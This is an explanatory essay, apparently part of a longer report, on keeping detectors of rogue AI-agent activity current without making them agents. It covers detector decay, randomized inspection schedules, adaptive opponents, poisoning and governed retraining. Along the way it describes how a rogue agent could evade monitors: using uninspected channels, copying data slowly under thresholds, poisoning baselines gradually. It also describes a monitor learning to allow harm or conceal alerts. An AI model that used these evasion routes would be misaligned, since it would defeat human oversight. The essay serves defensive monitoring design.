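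Retraining on a few recent examples recovered much of the loss. When the researchers labelled the 1% of new apps that the first classifier was least sure about and retrained it every month, its score rose from 0.58 to 0.71. That took 709 labels over two years, or about one a day. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised the score to 0.82. Labelling 1% of the apps therefore achieved slightly more than half the improvement of labelling them all for this classifier, and a little under 40% for the weakest one. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), cautions that even retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

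In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed the decay for longer, using more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014. The one that did best at first, which combined many decision trees, missed 1.7% of the malicious apps from those two years, 51% of those from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of those from 2018 to 2025. Its F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.59 and then to 0.47. These are averages, and the scores varied widely from year to year.

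Over the same periods, the classifier's false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.9% and then to 1.3%. The owner of a detector that decays in this way sees fewer false alerts and may conclude that it has improved, even though it now misses most of what it should catch. Missed activity doesn't trigger alerts, which is another reason to check a random sample of cleared activity, as OpenAI does.

One might expect a detector to last longer if it looks at what a program does instead of what its code contains. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested this on 858,859 apps. For each app they recorded features of the code, its behaviour when it ran in a closed environment, and a graph of which functions call which others. The F1 scores below, in per cent, are for the same kind of classifier as in the previous example:

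| Features | Test apps from the training period | After a short gap | After a long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Behaviour when run | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Graph of function calls | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| Best combination | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

Behaviour features decayed at least as badly as code features. Combining them helped after a long gap but not after a short one. The last row somewhat overstates how well combining works, because it gives the best of several ways of combining the features for each period, and an engineer in 2014 could not have known which would be best.

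All of these studies mix ordinary drift with adaptation by attackers. As *DRMD* (2025) explains, harmless apps change because developers add features, while malicious ones change to look more like harmless ones. Nobody can observe the same twelve years without detectors, so the figures show how long a fixed classifier lasts when attackers can adapt, but not how much of its decay they caused.

The labels add another uncertainty. Haque et al. and Kamol et al. counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they discarded the rest. Malware that fooled every product therefore counts as harmless, which probably makes the classifiers look better than they were. The proportion of apps that were malicious also varied between years in Haque et al.'s data, and F1 falls when malware is rarer, even if the classifier is equally good. The share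 of malicious apps missed doesn't depend on how common malware is, so it is the better measure of decay.

The numbers don't carry over directly to AI agents. An Android app is a file that someone can test again years later, while a monitor for rogue activity deals with behaviour in a particular company's systems. Companies may also replace the model behind an agent several times a year, so the monitor's performance could decay faster. The monitor's owner can still use the same method, by training on old records and testing only on later ones.

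### A fixed rule that an opponent can know

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that a fixed rule can sometimes work against an opponent who adapts. It applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. If each side has a finite number of options and the outcomes are known, each side has a fixed way of choosing at random that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, and no other way of choosing can guarantee more.

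Suppose a monitor can closely inspect only one channel each hour, either channel A, the outgoing network traffic, or channel B, the calls to internal services. If a rogue agent uses the inspected channel, the monitor catches it 90% of the time on A and 60% of the time on B. The monitor catches nothing on the channel it doesn't inspect.

A monitor that always inspects A catches nobody who uses B. Inspecting each channel half the time catches 45% of attempts on A and 30% on B, so an opponent who works this out will use B. The best guarantee comes from making the channels equally risky. If q is the probability of inspecting A, this means

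0.9q = 0.6(1 − q), so q = 0.4.

The monitor then catches 36% of attempts on each channel. It inspects B more often because inspections there are less effective. If an opponent makes five independent attempts, the monitor has a 1 − 0.64⁵ ≈ 89% chance of catching at least one, however the opponent divides them between the channels.

Knowing the 40% probability of inspecting A and remembering every past inspection doesn't help the opponent, as long as each choice is independent and unpredictable. A schedule that repeats A, B, A, B, B also inspects A 40% of the time, but an opponent who learns the pattern can avoid every inspection. The monitor doesn't need to plan, only to draw random numbers and apply a stored probability that somebody calculated beforehand by solving the equation.

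This protection can mean catching far fewer attempts if the opponent doesn't adapt. When 90% of attempts come through A whatever the monitor does, always inspecting A catches 81% of them, more than twice as many as the random schedule. A company that expects mostly careless agents might reasonably give up some of the guarantee and inspect A more often.

Suppose there is also a channel C, a shared storage system that nobody inspects. An opponent who finds it can avoid detection completely, and changing q won't help. The theorem is still true, but the company applied it to a game that left out C. Once the company knows about C and can detect half of the attempts it inspects there, it can solve the new game and get another fixed rule. That rule is to inspect A about 23% of the time, B 35% and C 42%, which catches 21% of attempts on any channel. Five attempts then carry a 69% risk of detection.

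So the monitor has to change when an opponent finds a new channel, but not when they switch between known ones. An opponent can also force a change by making inspections less effective. If the detection rate on channel A falls from 90% to 45%, the old schedule catches only 18% of attempts there. Someone therefore has to keep measuring detection rates and looking for missing channels. The search for channels is the open-ended part of the work, and people can do it between updates.

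The example leaves out false alerts and assumes that the opponent values all channels equally. A real agent might accept more risk on a channel that gives it something valuable, such as access to customer data. The company could include these values in the calculation, but it would usually have to guess them.

### Traces that are expensive to avoid

A monitor lasts longer if it watches things that an opponent can't easily stop doing. Let p be the probability that a detector catches an activity, L the opponent's loss if it does, and c the cost of avoiding the trace. Avoidance pays when

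c < pL.

An agent can change a file name or a server's address with almost no effort, so a detector that relies on these details may be out of date within hours. An agent can also easily slow its pace, which is why Bollinger and colleagues rate activity at an inhuman pace as a low-value trace. Model use is much harder to give up, because an agent that depends on a large model can't reason without one.

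A rogue agent also finds it hard to avoid large data transfers. Suppose an agent wants to copy 500 gigabytes out of a company, and a detector fires if an account sends more than 20 gigabytes in a day beyond its usual amount. The agent can stay within the limit, but the copy will take 25 days. If other detectors and chance discoveries together have a 5% probability of exposing it on any given day, the probability of exposure before the copy finishes is 1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%. A second rule that adds up each account's extra traffic over a month would catch the slow copy directly, because spreading a transfer out doesn't change its total size.

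Credential use is a durable signal for a similar reason. A service that checks permissions will normally refuse a request without a credential, so an agent must obtain another credential to get more access than its own allows. The service can log both the attempt to obtain it and its later use. A flaw in the service may let the agent in without a credential, but such flaws take effort to find, and engineers can fix them.

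A trace that is hard to avoid is not necessarily a good sign of rogue activity, since harmless agents leave the same traces. Traces can also become easier to avoid. Bollinger and colleagues warn that the opportunity for detection may be closing, and if capable models become cheap to run on ordinary hardware, monitoring traffic to model providers will be much less useful.

The evidence for durability is also indirect, because Bollinger and colleagues rely on expert judgement and the Android studies did not sort features by how hard they are to change. The Android studies do show that "watch behaviour" is too vague as advice, since the behavioural features in *McNdroid* included web domains, file paths and command strings, many of which a developer can change in minutes. It would be useful to repeat the test with only the features that are hard to change.

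### Learning from an opponent who is also learning

A monitor could adjust itself after every round, without engineers having to update it. Online learning is the study of systems that do this. In each round t, the learner chooses an action x_t and incurs a loss f_t. If the opponent reacts, the loss can depend on all the learner's actions so far, and is written f_t(x₁, …, x_t).

Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best single action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why the standard definition goes wrong when the opponent adapts. Over T rounds, ordinary regret is

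Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y).

The second sum describes an impossible situation. The learner switches to action y in every round, yet the opponent goes on reacting to the learner's original actions. Policy regret corrects this by supposing that the learner had chosen y from the beginning and that the opponent had reacted to that:

Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y).

Both definitions use expected losses when the learner chooses at random. They give the same result if the opponent ignores the learner's past actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

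The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a monitor inspects either A or B each day for 1,000 days, and an intruder responds only to the monitor's choice on the first day. If the monitor inspects B that day, the intruder leaves. If it inspects A, the intruder does one unit of damage on each of the remaining 999 days, whatever the monitor does then. In that case, the monitor's ordinary regret is zero, because inspecting B on any later day would have made no difference. Its policy regret is 999, because inspecting B from the start would have prevented all the damage.

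Arora and colleagues use an opponent like this to prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret if the opponent's memory is unlimited. For any probabilities the learner uses in the first round, some opponent punishes its most likely choice. With two actions, that choice has a probability of at least one half, so the expected policy regret over T rounds is at least about T/2. Running the learner for longer therefore doesn't bring its average loss per round close to that of the best fixed action. The opponent in the proof is artificial, but a real intruder might behave a little like it if the first blocked request revealed which defences a company uses.

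The result is consistent with the guarantee in the inspection game, where the random schedule catches 36% of attempts even if the opponent remembers everything. Policy regret is a harder standard because the learner must do about as well as the best fixed action would have done, and no learner can guarantee that against such an opponent.

A learner can do better if the opponent's reactions depend only on the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and make it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action, so the losses show how it responds to steady use of that action. The algorithm receives the average loss for the block and then chooses again. If R(J) limits its ordinary regret over J rounds, its policy regret is at most

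τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks waste fewer rounds on the opponent's outdated reactions but leave fewer chances to learn. For a standard algorithm that chooses among a few actions, a good block length makes the limit on total regret over T rounds grow in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The limit on average policy regret shrinks slowly as the number of rounds grows. Suppose there are two actions, an opponent that remembers three rounds, and losses between 0 and 1. With blocks of 15 rounds, the limit that Arora and colleagues give for the standard algorithm guarantees a policy regret of at most about 597 over 1,000 rounds. That is 60% of the worst possible loss, so the guarantee is very weak. Over a million rounds, blocks of 155 lower the limit to about 6% of the worst possible loss. A monitor that makes one choice a day will not run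 long enough to benefit, but one that makes thousands an hour might.

How much an opponent remembers depends partly on how the system is designed. An agent that starts each run with an empty memory has little to draw on from earlier runs. The OpenAI agents that shared tens of thousands of messages on a board could leave behind what they had learned when a run ended. Further training can preserve the effects of an encounter with the monitor indefinitely. A developer can limit an opponent's memory by clearing shared storage between runs and keeping the monitor's reactions out of the training data, which may help more than a better learning algorithm.

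### Reacting and steering

A detector can react to new data without a plan. Engineers collect recent sessions, reviewers label them as harmless or rogue, and a fixed procedure computes new parameters. The procedure uses only past data, so the same labelled records would produce the same parameters whether or not the next intruder was going to adapt.

The algorithms that Arora and colleagues study are harder to classify. They learn from the results of their own actions, and when the blocks are long, those results include the opponent's reactions. An algorithm can therefore learn to choose an action more often because of how the opponent responds to it, even though it contains no description of the opponent. By the causal test, the learning process has something like a goal of low loss, although it doesn't look ahead.

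Steering an opponent's future behaviour does require looking ahead. An analyst may leave an intruder alone for two days, hoping it will reveal other stolen accounts. The analyst has to predict and compare what the intruder will do with and without interference, and accept some damage now for a better result later. A monitor that made this choice itself would have an incentive to allow harm, and to conceal its own alerts, whenever it predicted an advantage, which is a strong reason to leave such decisions to people.

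How a company measures a monitor's performance also matters. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking its opponent into making every alternative look equally bad. A monitor rewarded for low ordinary regret might learn to do this. One rewarded for low policy regret would have an incentive to influence its opponent, which a designer may want to avoid. Retraining the monitor on independently labelled records does not directly create either incentive.

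### What the NIST proof covers

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. The announcement quotes him as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Adversarial prompts are instructions that people write to make a model break its rules, so the claim does not cover every fixed monitor.

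*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the full proof, which considers attacks through the prompt interface of a chatbot or an agent. An organisation has a policy that determines which prompts to accept and which to block. Vassilev first assumes that prompts can have any length. The policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that is also blocked. A checker accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. The theorem states that for every checker there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that the checker can never verify.

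That statement has the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose a checker could verify it for some x and a large n. A short program could then search through all prompts and all proofs and print the first x for which the checker accepts a proof. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes 20 bits to write down if n is a million. So a program much shorter than n bits prints x, and the statement is false. Gregory Chaitin used this argument in 1974 to prove a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

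The argument is about the length of programs, and it doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. A simple text search can enforce a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "explosive", even though there are infinitely many such prompts. The checker can't prove how long a program must be to print some of them, but it still blocks them all. The policy's weakness is that people can ask for the same harmful information without using the word, and the theorem doesn't address this gap between a written policy and what its writers wanted.

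Vassilev gives a second version for prompts of limited length, such as those real models accept. The number of such prompts is finite, so in principle a table could list the right decision for each one, but Vassilev acknowledges that the table would be too large for any organisation to build or test.

Nothing in Vassilev's proof describes what detectors do with telemetry, although the paper's list of guardrails includes anomaly detection, drift detection and audit trails. Vassilev suggests only that the approach may apply to other fields, such as managing computer networks. A rule that fires when a server connects to an address outside an approved list can check every connection it sees, however many there are. A language model that reads an agent's messages for signs of bad intent is closer to Vassilev's subject, because the same words can have several meanings.

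His practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails to cover them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. This aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The same reasoning supports using traces that are expensive to avoid.

### What watching can and cannot settle

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) comes closer to the problem of monitoring by considering a guardrail that decides whether a program may run. It proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. It also proves that no finite blacklist contains every dangerous program, though this result doesn't cover patterns that match infinitely many programs. A company can still block every dangerous program if it is willing to block some harmless ones too.

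*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) explains that watching a program long enough will reveal every violation of a rule such as "never perform this forbidden action", but no amount of watching can prove that the program will always comply. Its example is a program that tests the even numbers in order, starting from 4, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists but have never proved it, so nobody can currently certify the program as safe. If the program ever did perform the action, an observer would see it immediately.

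This result is fairly encouraging for a monitor, which has to notice violations but doesn't have to certify that an agent will always be safe. A hundred days without an alert don't prove that the agent is safe, but the detector can keep running. However, the observer must be able to see and recognise the forbidden action, and some rules don't describe a visible action. One such rule is that a report must not depend on a secret. Checking this would mean comparing the report with the one the same program would have written if the secret had been different. Pérez-Acle proves that observation can't reliably confirm either violations of this rule or compliance with it.

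The difficulty also depends on the opponent. Pérez-Acle found in simulations that the obstruction was rare among 2.2 million random programs, but it is certain for programs written to defeat the checker. One such program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If every program has a time limit, a checker can always reach the right answer, but for this program that takes about as long as running it to the end. A checker that plans is also a computation, so it faces the same limits. These theorems therefore give no reason to prefer an agent to a fixed detector.

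Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something visible instead of forbidding something vague. "Obtain a signed approval before writing to the database" is easier to check than "never misuse the database". A fixed detector can compare every write with the list of approvals and raise an alert if a write has no approval. The check still works if an agent changes its reasons, timing or wording, provided the detector sees every write and the agent can't forge the signature.

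## Can a monitor be kept up to date without becoming an agent?

Someone or something has to choose each change to a monitor. If the monitor chooses its own changes for their effect on its opponents, it has become an agent, however simple its detectors are. But engineers can also update a monitor without making it an agent.

### Four ways to update a detector

Suppose that rogue agents at a company begin sending data out in calendar invitations, which no detector examines.

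The company could rely on *hand-written rules*, which the detector has no part in choosing. An analyst notices the invitations and writes a rule that flags large attachments to outside addresses, and a colleague approves it.

With *approved retraining*, a program computes new parameters from sessions that people have labelled, and people compare the new version with the old one before releasing it. *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) reports that labels from people increased the share of frauds caught by an average of about 7% on one dataset and 4% on another.

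In *continuous learning*, the detector updates itself from its own stream of records, and nobody approves each version. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested this on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. It compared a detector that stayed fixed after its first month with two that were retrained every week, one on labels from people and the other on labels from its own previous version. The self-labeled detector was as accurate as the human-labeled one, but only with enough initial data and frequent retraining. Presumably each version still labeled most of the following week's prompts correctly, so a sudden change of tactics would be a harder test.

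The last option is *active experimentation*, in which the system chooses which data to collect and which defences to try. For example, it might block calendar invitations for half the accounts and watch where the data goes next. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, proposes fake servers that reconfigure themselves to learn as much as possible from intruders. In this untested design, the servers would also predict an intruder's next steps and change their behaviour to "steer" the intruder.

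A monitor clearly starts choosing actions for their effect on the world when it experiments, for example by blocking half the accounts, which changes what intruders do. A continuously learning detector may also send analysts the sessions it classifies with the least confidence and request labels, but those sessions have already happened, so the request affects only the next version's parameters.

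### Drexler and Gwern on improvement without goals

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent that improves itself. Developing a service is a separate task from providing it. A translation company can train a new version on more text, test it and release it, while the translator only translates. The upgrade is also a bounded task, which ends when the new version is ready. The service can therefore improve for decades without any component having a goal that lasts that long. Drexler adds that a stable product is easier to test thoroughly before release than one that keeps changing.

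This describes approved retraining well. Drexler also points out that a developer can pool experience from many copies of a system. If 1,000 companies use the same detector and the developer promptly corrects each new error, any one company has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the first to suffer a given error. Pooling helps less against an opponent who attacks all the companies on the same day.

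Drexler claims that human oversight need not slow basic AI research, where people can set objectives and watch for danger without taking part in each step. But he says that applications with direct effects on the world will often need extensive human involvement, and a detector is such an application.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises his report for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. A monitor's detector built on one of these models can change when the supplier updates the model, even if the monitor's owner has changed nothing.

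Gwern Branwen takes the opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only answers questions and leaves actions to people. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly because waiting for people is slow and partly because a system that chooses its own data and experiments learns better. Choosing data helps because a model already handles most data points correctly and learns almost nothing from them.

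A simple case shows how large the second advantage can be. Suppose each session has a score between 0 and 1, all sessions above some unknown boundary are rogue, and an analyst can label any session correctly. Finding the boundary to within 0.001 takes roughly 1,000 labels if sessions are picked at random. If the system always picks a session in the middle of the remaining range, ten labels are enough, because each label halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results of this form. Real data are messier, but labeling only the apps with the least certain classifications also improved the Android malware classifiers a lot.

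However, a detector can get this benefit without a goal by following a fixed rule, such as "Send the 50 sessions nearest the threshold to an analyst." This rule misses attacks that the detector confidently clears, because they are never near the threshold, so analysts also need a random sample of cleared sessions.

Experiments on real intruders are harder to replace. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then improved greatly by playing against itself. But it learned during development, where its moves affected nobody, so the example also fits Drexler's argument. A security company could do something similar by letting an attacking agent loose in a closed copy of its systems and training the next detector on the results. The planning would take place before release, and the detector in use would stay fixed. However, Go has exact rules, while a copy of a company's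 network would contain only the attacks that the agent can think of. Gwern is probably right that a system free to experiment on real opponents would learn some things sooner. A company can choose to give up part of that advantage, or have an analyst run the experiment.

### Incentives that nobody intended

A learning system can also acquire an incentive to change its surroundings when nobody has asked it to experiment. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can score better by predicting well or by making their future data easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the data "hidden" if the system behaves as if it were absent, and they built two small tests to see which training methods reveal it.

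In the prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner's prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step. The inflated prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error at that step but reduces the error at the next.

The other test is a game in which the learner plays against its own previous choice. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds one point to the next round's reward. Training was supposed to count only the current round, so a learner that works as designed should defect.

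Ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the learners often gave up some immediate accuracy or reward in exchange for easier conditions later. The selection step compares learners after their earlier choices have taken effect, so it favours any learner that happened to improve its own conditions. Larger populations and more frequent selection made this behaviour more common. The behaviour also appeared when population-based training was replaced with an outer method that adjusted learners according to their total reward over several steps.

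An outer selection step was not necessary. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to count only immediate rewards. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation coincided with good rewards and the method overestimated its value.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from whatever it changed. This returned most results to near normal, although some small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of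 users.

These are toy environments, but a security team could easily create the same kind of selection. Suppose it gives ten versions of a detector to ten groups of customers, lets each version suspend accounts, and after a month keeps the version with the fewest disputed alerts. A version that suspends unusual users in the first week will have fewer difficult cases afterwards, so it may have the fewest disputed alerts because it removed those users. The team can avoid this by scoring all ten versions on the same stored records, which none of them can affect.

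### How a detector changes its own training data

Even without such an incentive, a detector affects the data its successor learns from. If a script suspends an account after one alert, the records won't include what the account would have done next. If analysts label only sessions that raised alerts, and everything else counts as harmless, the next version learns to miss the same attacks. A prediction that influences what it predicts is called *performative*.

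A detector's predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If a detector flags night-time work, analysts look harder at it and find more problems there. If it flags large transfers, opponents split them up, so large transfers vanish from the records of rogue activity. The next version of the detector may then give size little weight, and large transfers return. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) tests a method for recognising drift caused by a model's own predictions. On simulated data, the method detected strong effects more often than weak ones and rarely raised false alarms.

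Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining then follows the rule

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t),

and it has settled when it returns the parameters it started with. They prove that retraining settles if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the condition as

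εβ / γ < 1.

Here ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change, β limits how strongly the loss function's slope responds to the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Five rounds are guaranteed to remove about 97% of the distance if this ratio is 0.5, but only about 41% if it is 0.9.

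In an invented example of what can go wrong, a detector forecasts the number of rogue transfers through a channel next week, and the company schedules more inspections when the forecast is higher. Without inspections there would be ten transfers, and the inspections added for each forecast transfer deter half a transfer. If every new version of the detector forecasts last week's number, the forecasts run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7. If the inspections added for each forecast transfer deter 1.2 transfers instead, a forecast of 10 leads to no transfers, the next forecast of 0 leads to ten, and the forecasts alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

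Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences what it predicts. Part of what it predicts must not depend on the model, and training must penalise large predictions heavily enough. In the example, a penalty that divides each new forecast by 1.5 makes the forecasts settle at about 3.7. The actual number is then 5.6, so the forecast is too low, but Hardt gives a formula for correcting it. The part that doesn't depend on the model resembles the traces that opponents can't easily avoid. Hardt notes that there may be no single stable point if opponents keep changing their tactics.

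*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the assumptions about how the data respond. It proves that a system approaches stability if it retrains repeatedly and chooses at random among its past versions.

A stable detector can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. If every rogue session a detector misses is labeled harmless in its training data, the detector can keep missing such sessions indefinitely. Labeling a random sample of cleared sessions can break this loop.

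Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish learning from steering, which helps to locate the step at which a detector starts choosing predictions for their effect on outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.1θ when the model predicts 0.5 + θ. Retraining settles at θ ≈ 0.22, where the prediction and the true probability are both about 72%. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. This prediction is slightly too high, but its average error is lower because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

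Ordinary retraining doesn't search for that point, because it treats the latest data as given. A procedure that minimizes error after its predictions are released does, so it chooses them partly for their effect on the coin. A continuously learning detector likewise chooses its alerts partly for their effects if its training rewards it for the results of those alerts.

### Poisoned training data

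An opponent can also poison a detector by adding misleading examples to its training data. Detectors that learn continuously are the most exposed, because they train on activity that the opponent can generate. Suppose a detector flags any account that exceeds last month's traffic by more than 20%, and relearns the baseline every month. An account that grows by 15% a month doubles its traffic in five months without ever raising an alert.

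Approved retraining is safer only if people check the labels. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) proposes feeding evasive attacks back into an intrusion detector's training after analysts filter out unreliable examples, partly to avoid adding false positives. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing attacks on machine-learning systems, considers how thoroughly the owner validates training data, how often the model retrains and how much feedback an attacker can see. Frequent retraining closes gaps sooner but also lets poisoned data take effect sooner.

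A monitor's owner can limit how much any one account contributes to training and compare each new baseline with both last month's and one from a year ago. The agents being monitored should not be able to write labels, and old attacks should stay in the training data. *CyberSentinel* (2025), a research system, retrains every 30 days on recent verified logins and discards old data. This keeps it current but might let an opponent reuse an old attack that it no longer detects.

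### When approval takes too long

Updates also have to arrive in time. Let G be the average time between new gaps, and C the time it takes to notice and close one. If engineers close gaps one at a time and C is less than G, the monitor has an open gap for a fraction C/G of the time. With a new gap every 30 days and 3 days to close it, that fraction is 10%.

If a new gap appears every 2 days and each takes 3 days to close, engineers who work on one gap at a time never catch up. After 30 days, 15 gaps have appeared and the engineers have closed at most 10. Working on several at once would stop the backlog from growing, but one or two gaps would always be open.

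Whether human approval is the bottleneck depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a monitor has a new gap every two days. Noticing the gap, retraining and testing take one day, and approval takes two, mostly spent waiting for a meeting. If a reviewer on call approves the update within two hours, the total falls from three days to 26 hours, and the monitor is exposed 54% of the time. Removing approval altogether would lower that only to 50%. If noticing a gap takes two and a half days, the engineers will fall behind even without approval.

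Gwern uses Amdahl's law to argue against human approval, because once the other steps are fast, the slowest step limits the speed of the whole system. If people account for half the delay in an automated trading system, no improvement elsewhere can make it more than twice as fast. The law also implies that removing approval saves little time when approval is a small part of the delay.

If new gaps appeared every hour, even a two-hour approval would be too slow. People could instead approve a class of changes in advance. For example, they might allow automatic updates to add alerts, up to a daily limit, but not to remove any. A bad update would waste reviewers' time but wouldn't make the detector miss more rogue activity.

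Recent systems give some idea of how quickly monitors are updated in practice. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a deployed system for managing risk in online shopping that starts retraining when a seven-day average of its performance falls by 5%. During a 90-day period, performance took about seven days to recover after retraining was triggered. Averaging may account for some of that week, because a seven-day average takes a week to fully reflect even an instant recovery. For the same reason, a sudden 5% fall would take a week to trigger retraining. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that checks its accuracy every day and replaces its models if the figure falls below 90%.

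A fixed schedule can be much slower. If a monitor is retrained every 30 days, as in CyberSentinel, a gap that appears at a random moment will remain for an average of 15 days before the next retraining. One new gap a month would therefore leave the monitor exposed about half the time. None of these systems watches AI agents, and a schedule doesn't show how long a gap actually stays open. A company can measure this by recording when each missed activity began, when someone noticed it and when a working update was in place.

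### Keeping updates within bounds

Drexler warns that someone could collapse the levels he separates, for instance by giving a learning system direct access to the internet and a financial target. A company has to enforce the separation if it wants its detector to remain a product of development and not become a developer.

Updating a monitor can start with numbered releases. Each release should keep the parameters, prompt, threshold and exact version of any outside model fixed, and include a list of the training data. An investigator can then work out which detector was running when an alert failed to fire. Engineers can also run a new release alongside the old one on the same records for a few days, without letting the new release's alerts trigger anything.

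Engineers should also test every release on past incidents that they have kept out of its training. If a release catches all of 59 such incidents, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of incidents like them. The result is weak evidence about new kinds of attack, and it becomes less reliable if the team tries 20 versions and keeps the best. The web-attack detector's daily check uses the same store of labelled events that its models train on, so old events can hide failures on new ones. If a class has 10,000 old events that the models classify correctly and analysts add 500 new ones that the models miss, accuracy on that class is still about 95%.

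A new version of a monitor can pass the test and still need a different threshold, because a score of 80 may no longer mean what it did. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) studies a procedure that watches a model in use, retrains it when it breaks, and then checks the threshold again. It also distinguishes between acting only when a change harms the model and acting whenever the inputs shift. The distinction matters because each unnecessary update could introduce an error.

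If a new detector release goes wrong, engineers should be able to restore the previous one within minutes. This rollback can be automatic, for example when alerts triple or the detector misses several planted test cases. But a rollback reopens any gap the new release had closed, and an opponent might flood the monitor with alerts to trigger one. An automatic rollback should therefore page a person, and urgent fixes are best kept as separate rules that a rollback doesn't remove.

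A detector should have no power to change its own objective or its sources of data. If it could stop reading a log that produces many difficult cases, its measured accuracy would rise. The detector can run with read-only parameters while a separate account does the training. People can sign any change to the labels, the measure of success or the list of logs. The Scientist AI proposal restricts training for a similar reason. A detector may still report that a log seems useless or that another would help, but an engineer decides whether to change what it reads.
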